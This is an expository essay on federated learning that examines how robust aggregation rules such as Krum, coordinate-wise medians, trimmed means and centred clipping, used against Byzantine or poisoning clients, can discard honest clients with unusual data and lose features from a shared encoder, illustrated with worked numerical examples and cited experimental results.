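# The tension between robust update selection and shared representation learning in federated training

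## Federated training, shared representations and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many clients, such as phones, hospitals or airlines, without collecting their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new model and sends it back to the clients, and the cycle repeats. Because the server never sees the data behind an update, it has little information for judging whether the update would damage the model. The common protection is robust aggregation, which limits the influence of any small group of clients, usually by discounting updates that lie far from the rest. Honest clients whose data is unusual also send such updates.

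### Federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had mobile phones in mind. At the start of round t the server holds parameters wₜ. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them wₜ. Each chosen client k then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, which means taking many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a small batch of examples. It ends with parameters of its own, wₖ, and returns them. The server computes

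wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (mₖ / M) · wₖ

where mₖ is the number of training examples client k holds and M is the total across the chosen clients. Since every client started from the same wₜ, this is the same as adding the weighted average of the updates, wₖ − wₜ, to the old model. If each client takes only one step, using all its data, its update is just its gradient times the step size, and the whole procedure reduces to ordinary gradient descent. Letting clients take many steps saves communication. In their experiments McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round.

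Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on how the networks were initialised. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because every client starts each round from the same parameters.

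Clients' data differ for ordinary reasons. A phone holds what one person types and photographs, and some people use their phones far more than others. When a phone can take part also depends on its owner, since phones belonging to speakers of American and British English tend to be plugged in at different hours. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe similar differences among airlines, which fly different engine variants under different maintenance regimes and so each see their own mixture of faults. They call this benign heterogeneity, to distinguish it from the adversarial heterogeneity that a compromised participant introduces.

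### A shared encoder and private heads

When clients' data differ enough, a single shared model can perform worse than models the clients train alone. In *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients so that each held only two. Federated averaging reached 42.65% accuracy on the clients' own test data, compared with 89.79% for clients that trained alone.

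Their remedy, FedRep, is a form of personalisation, in which each client keeps a model, or part of one, fitted to its own data. FedRep cuts the model in two. The encoder, φ, turns an input into a short list of k features and is common to all clients. The head, hᵢ, turns those features into a prediction and belongs to client i alone. The bet is that clients differ mainly in how features map to labels, while the features themselves (whatever makes a photograph recognisable, say) are useful to everyone. With fᵢ for client i's error and n for the number of clients, the goal is to find

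min over φ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ min over hᵢ of fᵢ(hᵢ, φ) ]

so the best encoder is the one that works well once every client has fitted its own best head to it.

Each round follows that nesting. The server sends the current encoder to the chosen clients. Each client starts with the head it saved the last time it took part, holds the encoder fixed, and trains the head for many steps (ten passes over its data in the experiments with real datasets). It then holds the head fixed and trains the encoder for one or a few passes. It sends back the encoder and keeps the head, and the server averages the encoders it receives. Clients train the head first because a badly fitted head would distort the encoder's gradient. In a synthetic regression problem, Collins and colleagues found that the encoder converged fastest when clients solved for their heads exactly, and more slowly when they took only one or ten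 steps.

Sharing a representation lets many clients' examples train one set of features. Collins and colleagues quantified this benefit for linear models with d input dimensions. A client that trains alone needs a number of examples proportional to d. With FedRep and n clients, each client needs a number proportional to d/n + log n, if one treats the number of features, k, and a few other quantities as constants. For d = 1,000 and 100 clients, these are 1,000 and about 15, before constant factors. A client that joins after the encoder is trained needs only about k examples to fit a head. The theorem assumes that all clients' true models share the same features, that labels carry no noise, and that the clients' heads are diverse enough to reveal every feature.

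Results on real images are less one-sided than the formula. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, local-only training beat FedRep, 89.79% to 87.70%. With five classes per client, FedRep led 75.68% to 70.68%. On CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per client, FedRep reached 56.10% and local-only training 41.29%. Every client in these three tests had 500 training images, so the 20-class clients had only about 25 per class and the most to gain from other clients' data. Training one model by federated averaging and then letting each client refit the head is simpler and came close to FedRep, with 87.65%, 73.68% and 55.44% on the same three tests. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining shared features with a private head, and less from FedRep's particular training schedule.

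### Untargeted poisoning and backdoors

Plain averaging protects none of this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, list faulty sensors and hardware bugs as sources of harmful updates, alongside clients that alter their training data or replace the local computation. The theory covers all of these cases with the pessimistic assumption that a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing, may send anything, may know what the others are sending, and may coordinate with other Byzantine clients. An honest client follows the training procedure, even if its data is unusual.

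Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general or to keep training from converging, and anyone who measures accuracy will notice it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger, and the model can perform as well as before on all other inputs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) points out that the usual measures of quality track how well a model has learned its main task and leave out whatever else it has learned. Finding a backdoor requires measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers can measure this in an experiment because they chose the trigger, but it is much harder for an operator who does not know the trigger.

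The distinction also limits the mathematical guarantees below, which concern the honest clients' average loss. A backdoor can leave that loss almost unchanged. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) states that its subject is overall accuracy and describes targeted backdoors as an open problem.

### Four robust aggregation rules

Four rules recur throughout the literature. It helps to see them work on the same input, so suppose that seven clients each send an update consisting of a single number:

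0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 12, 48

and that the server is set to tolerate f = 1 Byzantine client. The plain average is 12, larger than or equal to every update but one.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs one of the updates it receives. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, here four, and picks the update with the lowest total. The update 5 has 2, 8, 9 and 0 as its nearest neighbours and scores 9 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 59. The update 8 scores 62, and 48 scores 6,266, so Krum returns 5. Leaving the farthest updates out of the score is essential. If every distance counted, a few Byzantine clients could shift the group's centre by sending remote values, and another could get its update selected by placing it at that centre. Krum's original guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages the m updates with the lowest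 scores. With m = 6, it drops only 48 and returns 6.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each model parameter separately, which here is 8. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it removes the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. Here it drops 0 and 48 and returns 7.2. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* for clients whose data all come from one distribution.

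The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The distances are not squared, so a distant update has no more pull than a near one, and changing the 48 to 4,800 would not change the result. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, here 8. For longer updates, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. Given (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three clients sent zero in each position. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Pillutla and colleagues replace the average in federated averaging with an approximate geometric median. Their method needs about three times as much communication but does not require the server to see individual updates.

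### Heterogeneity and the robustness coefficient

Whether these outputs are any good depends on which clients were honest. Suppose the client that sent 48 was Byzantine. The honest average is then 6, and every rule lands closer to it than the plain average does. To judge such errors fairly one needs a measure of how much the honest clients disagree among themselves. Heterogeneity is the mean squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their own average:

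V = (1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f honest clients, xᵢ is what client i sends and x̄ is the honest average. For the six numbers from 0 to 12, V is 17.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, used this quantity to define what it means for a rule to be robust. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · V

for every possible set of inputs and for every choice of which n − f clients are the honest ones. The number κ (kappa) is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller one is better. The plain average has no finite κ, because one Byzantine client can push it as far as it likes.

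The phrase "every choice" carries most of the weight. Take the same seven numbers, but suppose that 48 came from an honest client with unusual data and that the Byzantine client was the one that sent 0. The honest average is now 14 and V is 241. The server has received exactly what it received before, so each rule returns exactly what it returned before. The table gives the squared error in both cases, with the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for each rule, worked out for n = 7 and f = 1. (Their Krum counts one neighbour more than the original, and it also picks 5.)

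| Rule | Output | Squared error if 48 is Byzantine | Squared error if 48 is honest and 0 is Byzantine | Proved κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12 | 36 | 4 | none |
| Krum | 5 | 1 | 81 | 7.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8 | 4 | 36 | 5.76 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.2 | 1.44 | 46.24 | 1.44 |
| Geometric median | 8 | 4 | 36 | 5.76 |

In the second case, the plain average is the most accurate of the five rules, and Krum, which had been the best of the robust rules, is the worst. The robust rules still meet their guarantees, which allow more error as honest clients become more different from one another. With κ = 1.44, the trimmed mean's squared error can be as high as about 24 when V is 17, and about 347 when V is 241.

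No rule can avoid this entirely, as Allouah and colleagues show with a short argument. Let n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If the clients that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest clients all sent 0, so V is zero and a robust rule must output exactly 0. Suppose instead that f of the clients that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest average is then f/(n − f), but the rule receives the same inputs and still outputs 0. Applying the definition to this second case gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) for any rule. For seven clients with one Byzantine, this lower bound is 0.2.

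The error carries through to training. Allouah and colleagues consider a server that runs gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, and honest clients whose heterogeneity is at most G². After T steps, the squared size of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. More training shrinks only the second term. For any algorithm, there are cases in which an error of order (f/n)·G² remains. If honest clients all had the same data, G would be zero, and so would both the 4κG² term and this remaining error.

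The ranking of the rules is less settled than the table suggests, because the proved values of κ are upper bounds. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ that works for it, and bound it from above and below. For n = 7 and f = 1, their formulas place Krum's coefficient between 1 and about 7, and that of Multi-Krum with m = 6 between 0.8 and about 3.3. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not yet establish which rule is safer in the worst case. The coefficients cover the worst case over all inputs, and a rule can behave much better on a particular set of clients. The same work also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years.

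Robust aggregation rules treat an update's distance from the others as a reason to reduce that client's influence. But an update may be distant because the client has different data, and that client may be the only source of a feature that the shared encoder needs in order to serve everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe the server's inability to distinguish honest heterogeneity from adversarial behaviour as the fundamental limitation of the field. Private heads might ease the conflict by absorbing some of the differences between clients before the server compares updates, but the remaining encoder updates can still differ and can still carry poison. The question is how much a shared representation loses when the server discounts outlying clients, and whether it can be protected from Byzantine clients without that loss.

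## Digit recognition with no attacker present

Robust aggregation rules can damage a model even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with an example in which each client sends either +1 or −1, and one more client sends +1 than −1. With eleven clients, the average is 1/11, but the median is +1. The geometric median is also +1, because it equals the median for single numbers. Krum returns +1 too, because clients in the larger group have more neighbours at distance zero. With 1,001 clients, the average shrinks to about 0.001, but all three rules still return +1.

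These rules return something close to a typical update, and here no client holds a value near the average. The trimmed mean does better. When set to tolerate one Byzantine client among the eleven, it drops one value from each end and returns 1/9. The same can happen in image classification. If each client holds images of only one or two classes, its gradient pulls the model towards those classes, and no single client's gradient suits all the classes.

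### Ten digits, unequally common

Karimireddy and colleagues then trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Every client was honest and shared the whole network, with no private heads. The main text gives the number of clients as 20, but the appendix gives it as 24. The researchers kept about half as many examples of each digit as of the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many examples as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and split them in order into equal parts, one for each client. About half the clients therefore held only the most common digit, about another quarter held mainly the second most common, and the six rarest digits together filled only one or two clients.

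The table shows each rule's test accuracy in this experiment and in a second one, in which Byzantine clients carried out the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attacker, similar clients | No attacker, split by digit | Mimic attack, similar clients | Mimic attack, split by digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
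| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the low scores in the second column to mean that the model learned only the two or three most common digits. The scores are consistent with this, since the two most common digits make up about 75% of the data and the top three about 87.5%. Because the test set had the same proportions, the scores understate the failure. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that recognized only three of them would score about 30%.

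The way the rules work suggests how this happens. Once the model recognises the common digits, the many clients that hold them send gradients close to zero because they have little left to correct. The few clients with rare digits still send large gradients, which are now outliers. The median of each parameter and the geometric median are then both close to zero, and Krum picks one of the near-zero updates. Training therefore stalls before the model learns the rare digits.

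Larger batches do not solve the problem. Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier seen a similar failure among clients with identically distributed data when each client computed its gradient from a single example. Those gradients differed only by chance, so averaging over more examples brought them closer together. When one client holds only zeros and another only sevens, a larger batch makes each client's estimate of its own gradient more precise but does not bring the two gradients closer. The researchers concluded that a rule has to select honest clients about equally often, as well as avoid Byzantine ones. They therefore proposed bucketing, which averages updates in small random groups before applying a rule.

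### The mimic attack

The second experiment used equally common digits and 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. These five sent exact copies of one honest client's update. Nothing they sent was harmful in itself, but the copies made one client's data look far more common than it was. When all clients had similar data, this hardly mattered. When the data was split by digit, Krum fell to 37.33% and the coordinate-wise median to 64.27%, while plain averaging kept 92.73%. (Training was much shorter than in the first experiment, which probably explains why even the best scores are near 93%.)

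Averaging still works because the copies can only change how much weight each client gets. The copied client's share of the total rises from 5% to 24%, and each of the other 19 honest clients still contributes 4%. Krum does not guarantee the other clients any contribution. The six identical updates are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores and makes Krum more likely to return the copied client's update round after round.

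A filter that judges updates by their content must accept or reject a perfect copy along with the original. A server could look for duplicates instead. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system without a central server in which participants commit to their updates before revealing them, and a shared ledger exposes anyone who submits an exact copy. Near-copies are harder to handle, because honest clients with similar data also send similar updates.

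### Centred clipping

Centred clipping, which the same three researchers had introduced earlier, held up in both experiments. It limits how far each update can pull the result, and it drops none of them. The server starts from a guess v, usually the result of the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

where τ is the clipping radius. An update within distance τ of v counts in full. One that lies farther away keeps its direction, but the rule shortens its pull to length τ.

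The seven updates from the previous section were 0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 48. If v is 7 and the radius τ is 13, only 48 lies more than 13 away from v. Clipping reduces its difference from v from 41 to 13, and the result is 8. With a radius of 41 or more, the rule clips nothing and returns the plain average, 12. With a radius of 1, every update's difference from v becomes 1 or −1, and the result is 7.14, barely different from v.

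The radius therefore determines what kind of rule this is, and someone has to set it. Karimireddy and colleagues used 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum coefficient, which controls how much a client's earlier gradients contribute to each update. In the two experiments above, β was zero, so the radius was 10. They reported that this formula usually worked but failed at β = 0.99 when Byzantine clients trained on wrong labels. They recommended centred clipping for practical use and left a radius that adjusts itself as an open problem.

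The clipping method's score of 98.78% with no attacker, against 98.75% for plain averaging, could also result from a radius so wide that it seldom clips anything. Such a radius would offer little protection against large harmful updates. For example, if honest updates lie about 1 away from the clipping center v and the radius is 10, five Byzantine clients out of 20 can move the result by 2.5, while the 15 honest clients can move it by at most about 0.75.

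Theory does supply a suitable radius, but the server cannot compute it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that centred clipping is (f, κ)-robust for any Byzantine share δ below one half, provided that

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (‖v − x̄‖² + V)

where x̄ is the honest average and V the heterogeneity, neither of which the server knows. In the seven-client example, with v still at 7, this radius is about 10.4 if the client that sent 48 is Byzantine. If that client is honest and the one that sent 0 is Byzantine, the radius is about 41.7, wide enough to clip nothing. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases.

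Wang and colleagues also found that centred clipping has a lasting bias. An update still pulls the result with strength τ however far away it is, so Byzantine clients that all push in one direction shift the result. This shift grows with heterogeneity and with the share of Byzantine clients. Their own rule gives zero weight to any update beyond the radius, which removes the bias in their examples. But it also drops clients again, possibly including honest ones with unusual data.

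*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) tested fixed limits on the length of updates, applied before a robust rule. On MNIST, with 15 clients and five kinds of attack, the best limit depended on both the attack and how much the clients' data differed. The paper calls finding a fixed limit that always works "difficult (if not impossible)" and proposes a limit that adapts during training.

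### Tests on harder images and larger models

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight robust rules on MNIST, an easy dataset, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The 20 clients held extremely uneven mixtures of classes, and each client was missing some classes entirely. Clients took either one or 50 training steps per round. The table shows results for plain averaging and six of the eight rules with no attacker present. Both datasets have ten classes, so an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

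| Rule | MNIST, one step | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.70% | 81.15% | 63.35% |
| Krum | 78.57% | 10.00% | 27.09% |
| Geometric median | 57.59% | 17.09% | 27.95% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.10% | 10.00% | 57.62% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.70% | 80.98% | 62.98% |
| Centred clipping | 96.69% | 53.44% | 63.39% |
| Clustering | 96.79% | 79.37% | 61.45% |

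The pattern from the digit experiment reappears on CIFAR-10 and is more severe. Krum and both medians lose much of their accuracy even without an attacker, while the rules that average most of the updates stay close to plain averaging. Clustering splits the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. The trimmed mean's result may overstate how well it performs. On MNIST it matches plain averaging to the second decimal place, which suggests that it trimmed nothing when there were no Byzantine clients to tolerate. Centred clipping's 53.44% is also hard to interpret, because it reached 80.23% in the same setting under a mild attack. Under attacks with very large updates, it fell to about 10% on both datasets, as expected if the clipping radius was too wide.

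Larger models that have already learned general visual features might be less fragile. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, in *FedSECA* (2024), tested this on three image tasks, two of which started from models pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of unequal class sizes. These are the scores with no attacker:

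| Rule | CIFAR-10, 5 clients, trained from scratch | Satellite images, 7 regions, pre-trained | Skin lesions, 6 hospitals, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Geometric median | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Krum still performed poorly with pre-training, and it did worst on the skin images, where the differences between clients came from real hospitals. The geometric median and the trimmed mean lost little or no accuracy on the first two tasks and more on the third, whose classes are hard to tell apart. Centred clipping again matched plain averaging but again collapsed under several strong attacks.

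The mimic attack seems weaker in these later tests. Benjamin and colleagues describe its effect as minimal in most cases, although it lowered the geometric median's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.88 to 0.71. On the skin images, Krum scored 0.67 under the attack and 0.22 without it. Krum returns a single client's update, so its score depends heavily on which client it selects. Presumably the copies steered it towards a client with more useful data than the one it would otherwise have selected.

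Whether a robust rule is worth using depends on how much attackers would damage an undefended model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, with less extreme heterogeneity than Li and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, with one training step per round and similar data across clients, Krum averaged 65.8% across the attacks meant to degrade the model, compared with 57.4% for plain averaging. With heterogeneous data, Krum averaged 43.9% and plain averaging 51.1%. The geometric median still helped, at 63.4%, and FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own small clean dataset, did best at 69.3%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there were "almost no robust defense methods available" for heterogeneous data.

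Expelling a participant does more harm than discounting one of its updates. Abed and colleagues point out that permanently removing an honest participant for sending unusual updates deprives the shared model of that participant's data. Their design therefore only suspends such participants for a limited time and reserves permanent removal for misconduct that the ledger proves.

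## A two-feature example of what selection removes

In the digit experiments, clients shared the whole network, so the model could fail on a rare digit because of its final layer as easily as because of the features beneath it. Private heads solve only the problem in the final layer, because each client fits its own. In the linear version of FedRep, for which Collins and colleagues proved their guarantee, one can follow a single feature by hand and see where a robust rule discards it.

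### How clients teach a shared encoder

In the linear model of Collins and colleagues, an input x is a list of d numbers. The true encoder is a matrix B* with d rows and k columns, and each column defines one feature as a weighted sum of the inputs. Client i has a true head wᵢ*, a list of k weights, and its labels are

y = wᵢ*ᵀ B*ᵀ x

If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1, an encoder B with a head w has the expected loss

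fᵢ(w, B) = ½ ‖Bw − B*wᵢ*‖²

Client i's data therefore depends on the true encoder only through the product B*wᵢ*, which is a single direction in the input space, so no client can reveal more than one direction by itself. A single model shared by all clients also learns only one direction, the average of theirs. With private heads, the n clients supply n separate equations. Together these determine the space that the true features span, provided that the clients' heads span all k dimensions.

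Collins and colleagues call this condition client diversity and point out that recovery is impossible without it, because the clients' data may then contain no information about one or more features. Each combination of features, scaled to unit length, has an average squared weight across the clients' heads. The smallest of these averages measures diversity, and its square root is the quantity in the theorem, the smallest singular value of the matrix of heads. This singular value is zero if some combination of features appears in no client's head.

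In FedRep's guarantee, each round multiplies the bound on the encoder's error by a factor that gets closer to 1 as the smallest average falls. At zero, the bound stops shrinking. The number of examples required from each client also grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest averages. This ratio is 1 when half the clients use each feature. If the split is eight to two, the ratio is 4 and the guarantee requires 16 times as many examples, even when the server averages honestly.

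The next step is to see what one client contributes. After fitting its head w to the current encoder, a client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to B:

(Bw − B*wᵢ*) wᵀ

This is the outer product of the client's remaining error, a column of d numbers, and its own head, a row of k numbers. Column j of the gradient is the error multiplied by wⱼ, so a client whose head gives column j no weight sends no correction for it, and the other clients have to supply that correction.

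### Ten clients, two features

In this invented example, ten honest clients share an encoder with two features, and each input consists of four numbers. True features 1 and 2 are the first and second of these numbers. Eight clients have the head (1, 0), so their labels equal feature 1, and the other two have the head (0, 1), so their labels equal feature 2. Every client takes part in every round and has unlimited data, so its gradients contain no noise.

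Training starts from an encoder that is partly right about both features:

- column 1 is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)
- column 2 is (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)

Columns 1 and 2 of the encoder overlap true features 1 and 2, respectively, by 0.6, and each column is orthogonal to the other feature. A client's best head for this encoder is therefore 0.6 times its true head. The table shows what each client then sends, written as a proposed change (the negative of the gradient).

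| | Eight majority clients | Two minority clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted head | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change to column 1 | (0.384, 0, −0.288, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Change to column 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.384, 0, −0.288) |

The labels have variance 1, so an error of 0.64 means the model fails to explain 64% of the variation. Both groups start with the same error, and their messages are equally long. The only difference is that one message arrives eight times and the other twice.

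Now let the server tolerate f = 2 Byzantine clients and apply each of the four rules.

Krum scores each message by summing the squared distances to its nearest n − f − 2 = 6 neighbours. A majority message has seven exact copies among the others, so it scores 0. A minority message has one copy and five neighbours at a squared distance of 0.46, so it scores 2.30. Krum returns the majority message because it has the lower score.

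In every position of column 2, at least eight of the ten values are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is zero. The trimmed mean drops both minority values and averages only zeros. The geometric median returns the majority message because moving towards the minority would increase the distance to each of the eight majority clients' messages by the length of the move, and reduce the distance to each of the other two by at most that length.

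All four rules therefore return the majority message, and column 2 receives no update. Plain averaging gives the minority's correction a weight of 0.2.

Column 2 has not changed, so in the next round the two minority clients still have an error of 0.64 and send the same message. The majority clients' messages still contain no change to column 2. The table shows both groups' errors over 20 rounds with a step size of 1, where the server rescales each column to unit length after every step.

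| Round | Averaging, majority | Averaging, minority | Robust rules, majority | Robust rules, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.35 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |

The robust rules reduce the majority's error slightly faster than averaging does, because they do not dilute the majority's updates with the minority's. After a few rounds the majority clients have nothing left to correct and send zeros. From then on, only the minority clients send corrections, and the server discards them every time. To an operator who watches only the average error over the ten clients, which falls from 0.64 to 0.13, training looks successful.

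Excluding clients at random would do much less damage. If the server averaged the messages of five randomly chosen clients per round, about 22% of rounds would include neither minority client, and column 2 would still improve in the rest. The robust rules exclude both minority clients in every round, which has the same effect on column 2 as training without them.

Private heads help the minority somewhat. If all ten clients shared one linear model and the server used any of the four rules, the model would converge to the majority's labels and the minority's error would be 2, which is worse than always predicting zero. With private heads, the minority's error is 0.64. But the heads cannot recover what the encoder leaves out, however much data a minority client has, whereas a minority client that trained alone on enough data would reach an error of zero.

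The robust rules also hurt clients that join later. Suppose a new client's labels depend equally on both features, with the head (0.71, 0.71). The client can fit its data perfectly with the encoder that averaging produces, but its lowest possible error is 0.32 with the encoder that the robust rules produce.

The loss would also occur from a less convenient starting point. The majority clients' messages would then change column 2 as well, but only to reduce their own error on feature 1. The eight messages would still be identical, and all four rules would still return them unchanged.

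A better initialisation has the same difficulty. In the procedure of Collins and colleagues, each client first sends the average of y²xxᵀ over its examples. The server then averages these matrices and extracts their k leading directions. With normally distributed inputs, averaging the ten clients' matrices would reveal both true features immediately. If the server took a geometric median instead, it would get the majority's matrix, in which every direction other than feature 1 looks the same, so it could not tell where feature 2 lies.

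### Different senders, identical messages

No rule based only on the clients' messages can distinguish the two honest minority clients in this example from Byzantine ones. Two Byzantine clients could run the honest procedure on made-up data whose labels equal the second input, and they would send exactly what the honest clients send. Observing more rounds would not help, because the Byzantine clients could keep the same made-up data throughout training.

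Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound that applies to any algorithm. In their proof, each client tries to move a single number x to a target value. In one version, all clients are honest, and a fraction δ of them have a different target from the rest. In the other, that same fraction is Byzantine and only acts as if it had that target.

Suppose eight of ten clients have losses that are lowest at 0, and the other two at 1. If all ten are honest, their average loss is lowest at 0.2. If the two are Byzantine, the honest clients' average loss is lowest at 0. The algorithm returns the same value in both cases, so that value must be at least 0.1 from the minimum in one of them. In general, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at least δζ²/4 in one case, where ζ² is the limit on heterogeneity. Here δ and ζ² are both 0.2, so the bound is 0.01. It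 holds however many gradients the algorithm computes and however long it runs.

The bound does not determine how the error is divided between the two cases. An algorithm that returned 0.1 would split it evenly. The four robust rules return 0, so they have no error if the two clients are attackers and the full error if the clients are honest.

Allouah and colleagues proved that the robustness coefficient κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 2/6 = 1/3 for ten clients and f = 2. To see what this permits, suppose that in the two-feature example, two of the eight majority senders are Byzantine clients that copy the majority message, as in the mimic attack. The honest clients are then six majority clients and the two minority clients, so the minority is a quarter of them.

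If D is the distance between the two kinds of message, the honest average lies D/4 from the majority message, towards the minority message. A rule that returns the majority message therefore has a squared error of D²/16. The heterogeneity of the honest clients is ¼ · ¾ · D² = 3D²/16. The ratio of error to heterogeneity is 1/3, the lowest κ that any rule can achieve. A rule with the best possible worst-case guarantee may thus completely ignore the minority, which is a quarter of the honest clients.

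With ten clients and f = 2, every (f, κ)-robust rule must lose feature 2. The eight identical messages could be the honest ones, in which case the honest messages have zero heterogeneity and a rule with any finite κ must return the majority message exactly. A rule that gives the minority even a small weight therefore cannot have this form of guarantee.

The training guarantee is of little use here for the same reason. Once the encoder has learned feature 1, the six honest majority clients send zeros, so the honest average contains only the minority's correction and has a squared length of 0.0144. The guarantee allows an error of one third of the heterogeneity, which is 0.0432 / 3 = 0.0144. This equals the squared length of the correction, which is all the encoder still has to learn.

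One could object that this definition treats two very unequal mistakes as equivalent. If the server averaged the messages and the two minority senders were Byzantine, the encoder would learn a feature that no honest client needed, which would slow the majority's progress a little but do no other harm. But if the server rejected two honest clients, they would permanently have an error of 0.64.

The objection is fair for these messages, but attackers can choose others. Suppose two attackers instead push column 1 away from feature 1 in every round, with messages of length 0.48, the same as an honest client's first message. Under plain averaging, the eight honest clients would settle at an error of about 0.015, which is still small compared with 0.64. However, plain averaging does not limit message length, and attackers could ruin the encoder for everyone by sending much longer messages. The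 case for accepting unusual messages therefore depends on limiting how much any one message can change the encoder.

### When the feature survives

The argument holds only if at most f clients use the rare feature. If three clients had the head (0, 1) and seven had (1, 0), the trimmed mean with f = 2 would remove only two of the three minority values. One of the six remaining values would carry the correction, giving it a weight of 1/6, compared with 3/10 under averaging. Feature 2 would still improve, but more slowly.

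Krum and the two medians would still return the majority message, even if the split were six to four, just as they returned +1 when barely more than half the clients sent it. Allouah and colleagues use a similar near-even split to show that the κ of these rules stays near or above 1 in large groups, however few the attackers. With 100 clients and one attacker, κ is at least 0.98 for these three rules, while its proved upper limit for the trimmed mean is about 0.06.

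The choice of f therefore determines both the number of attackers the server can withstand and the size of the largest group of honest clients it may ignore. Setting f = 1 in the original example would let the trimmed mean keep feature 2, with a weight of 1/8, but the server would no longer be configured to tolerate two attackers.

A feature can also survive because other clients use it. Suppose that four of the majority clients have the head (0.8, 0.6) and the other four have (0.8, −0.6), while the minority clients keep (0, 1). Each majority client now also sends a correction to column 2. The parts of their messages that mix the two features have opposite signs in the two groups, and the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both reduce them to zero. Column 2 then receives the minority's original correction with a weight of 0.36. The server still gives the two minority clients no special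 treatment, but their errors fall to zero because the majority's updates train the encoder on the feature the minority needs.

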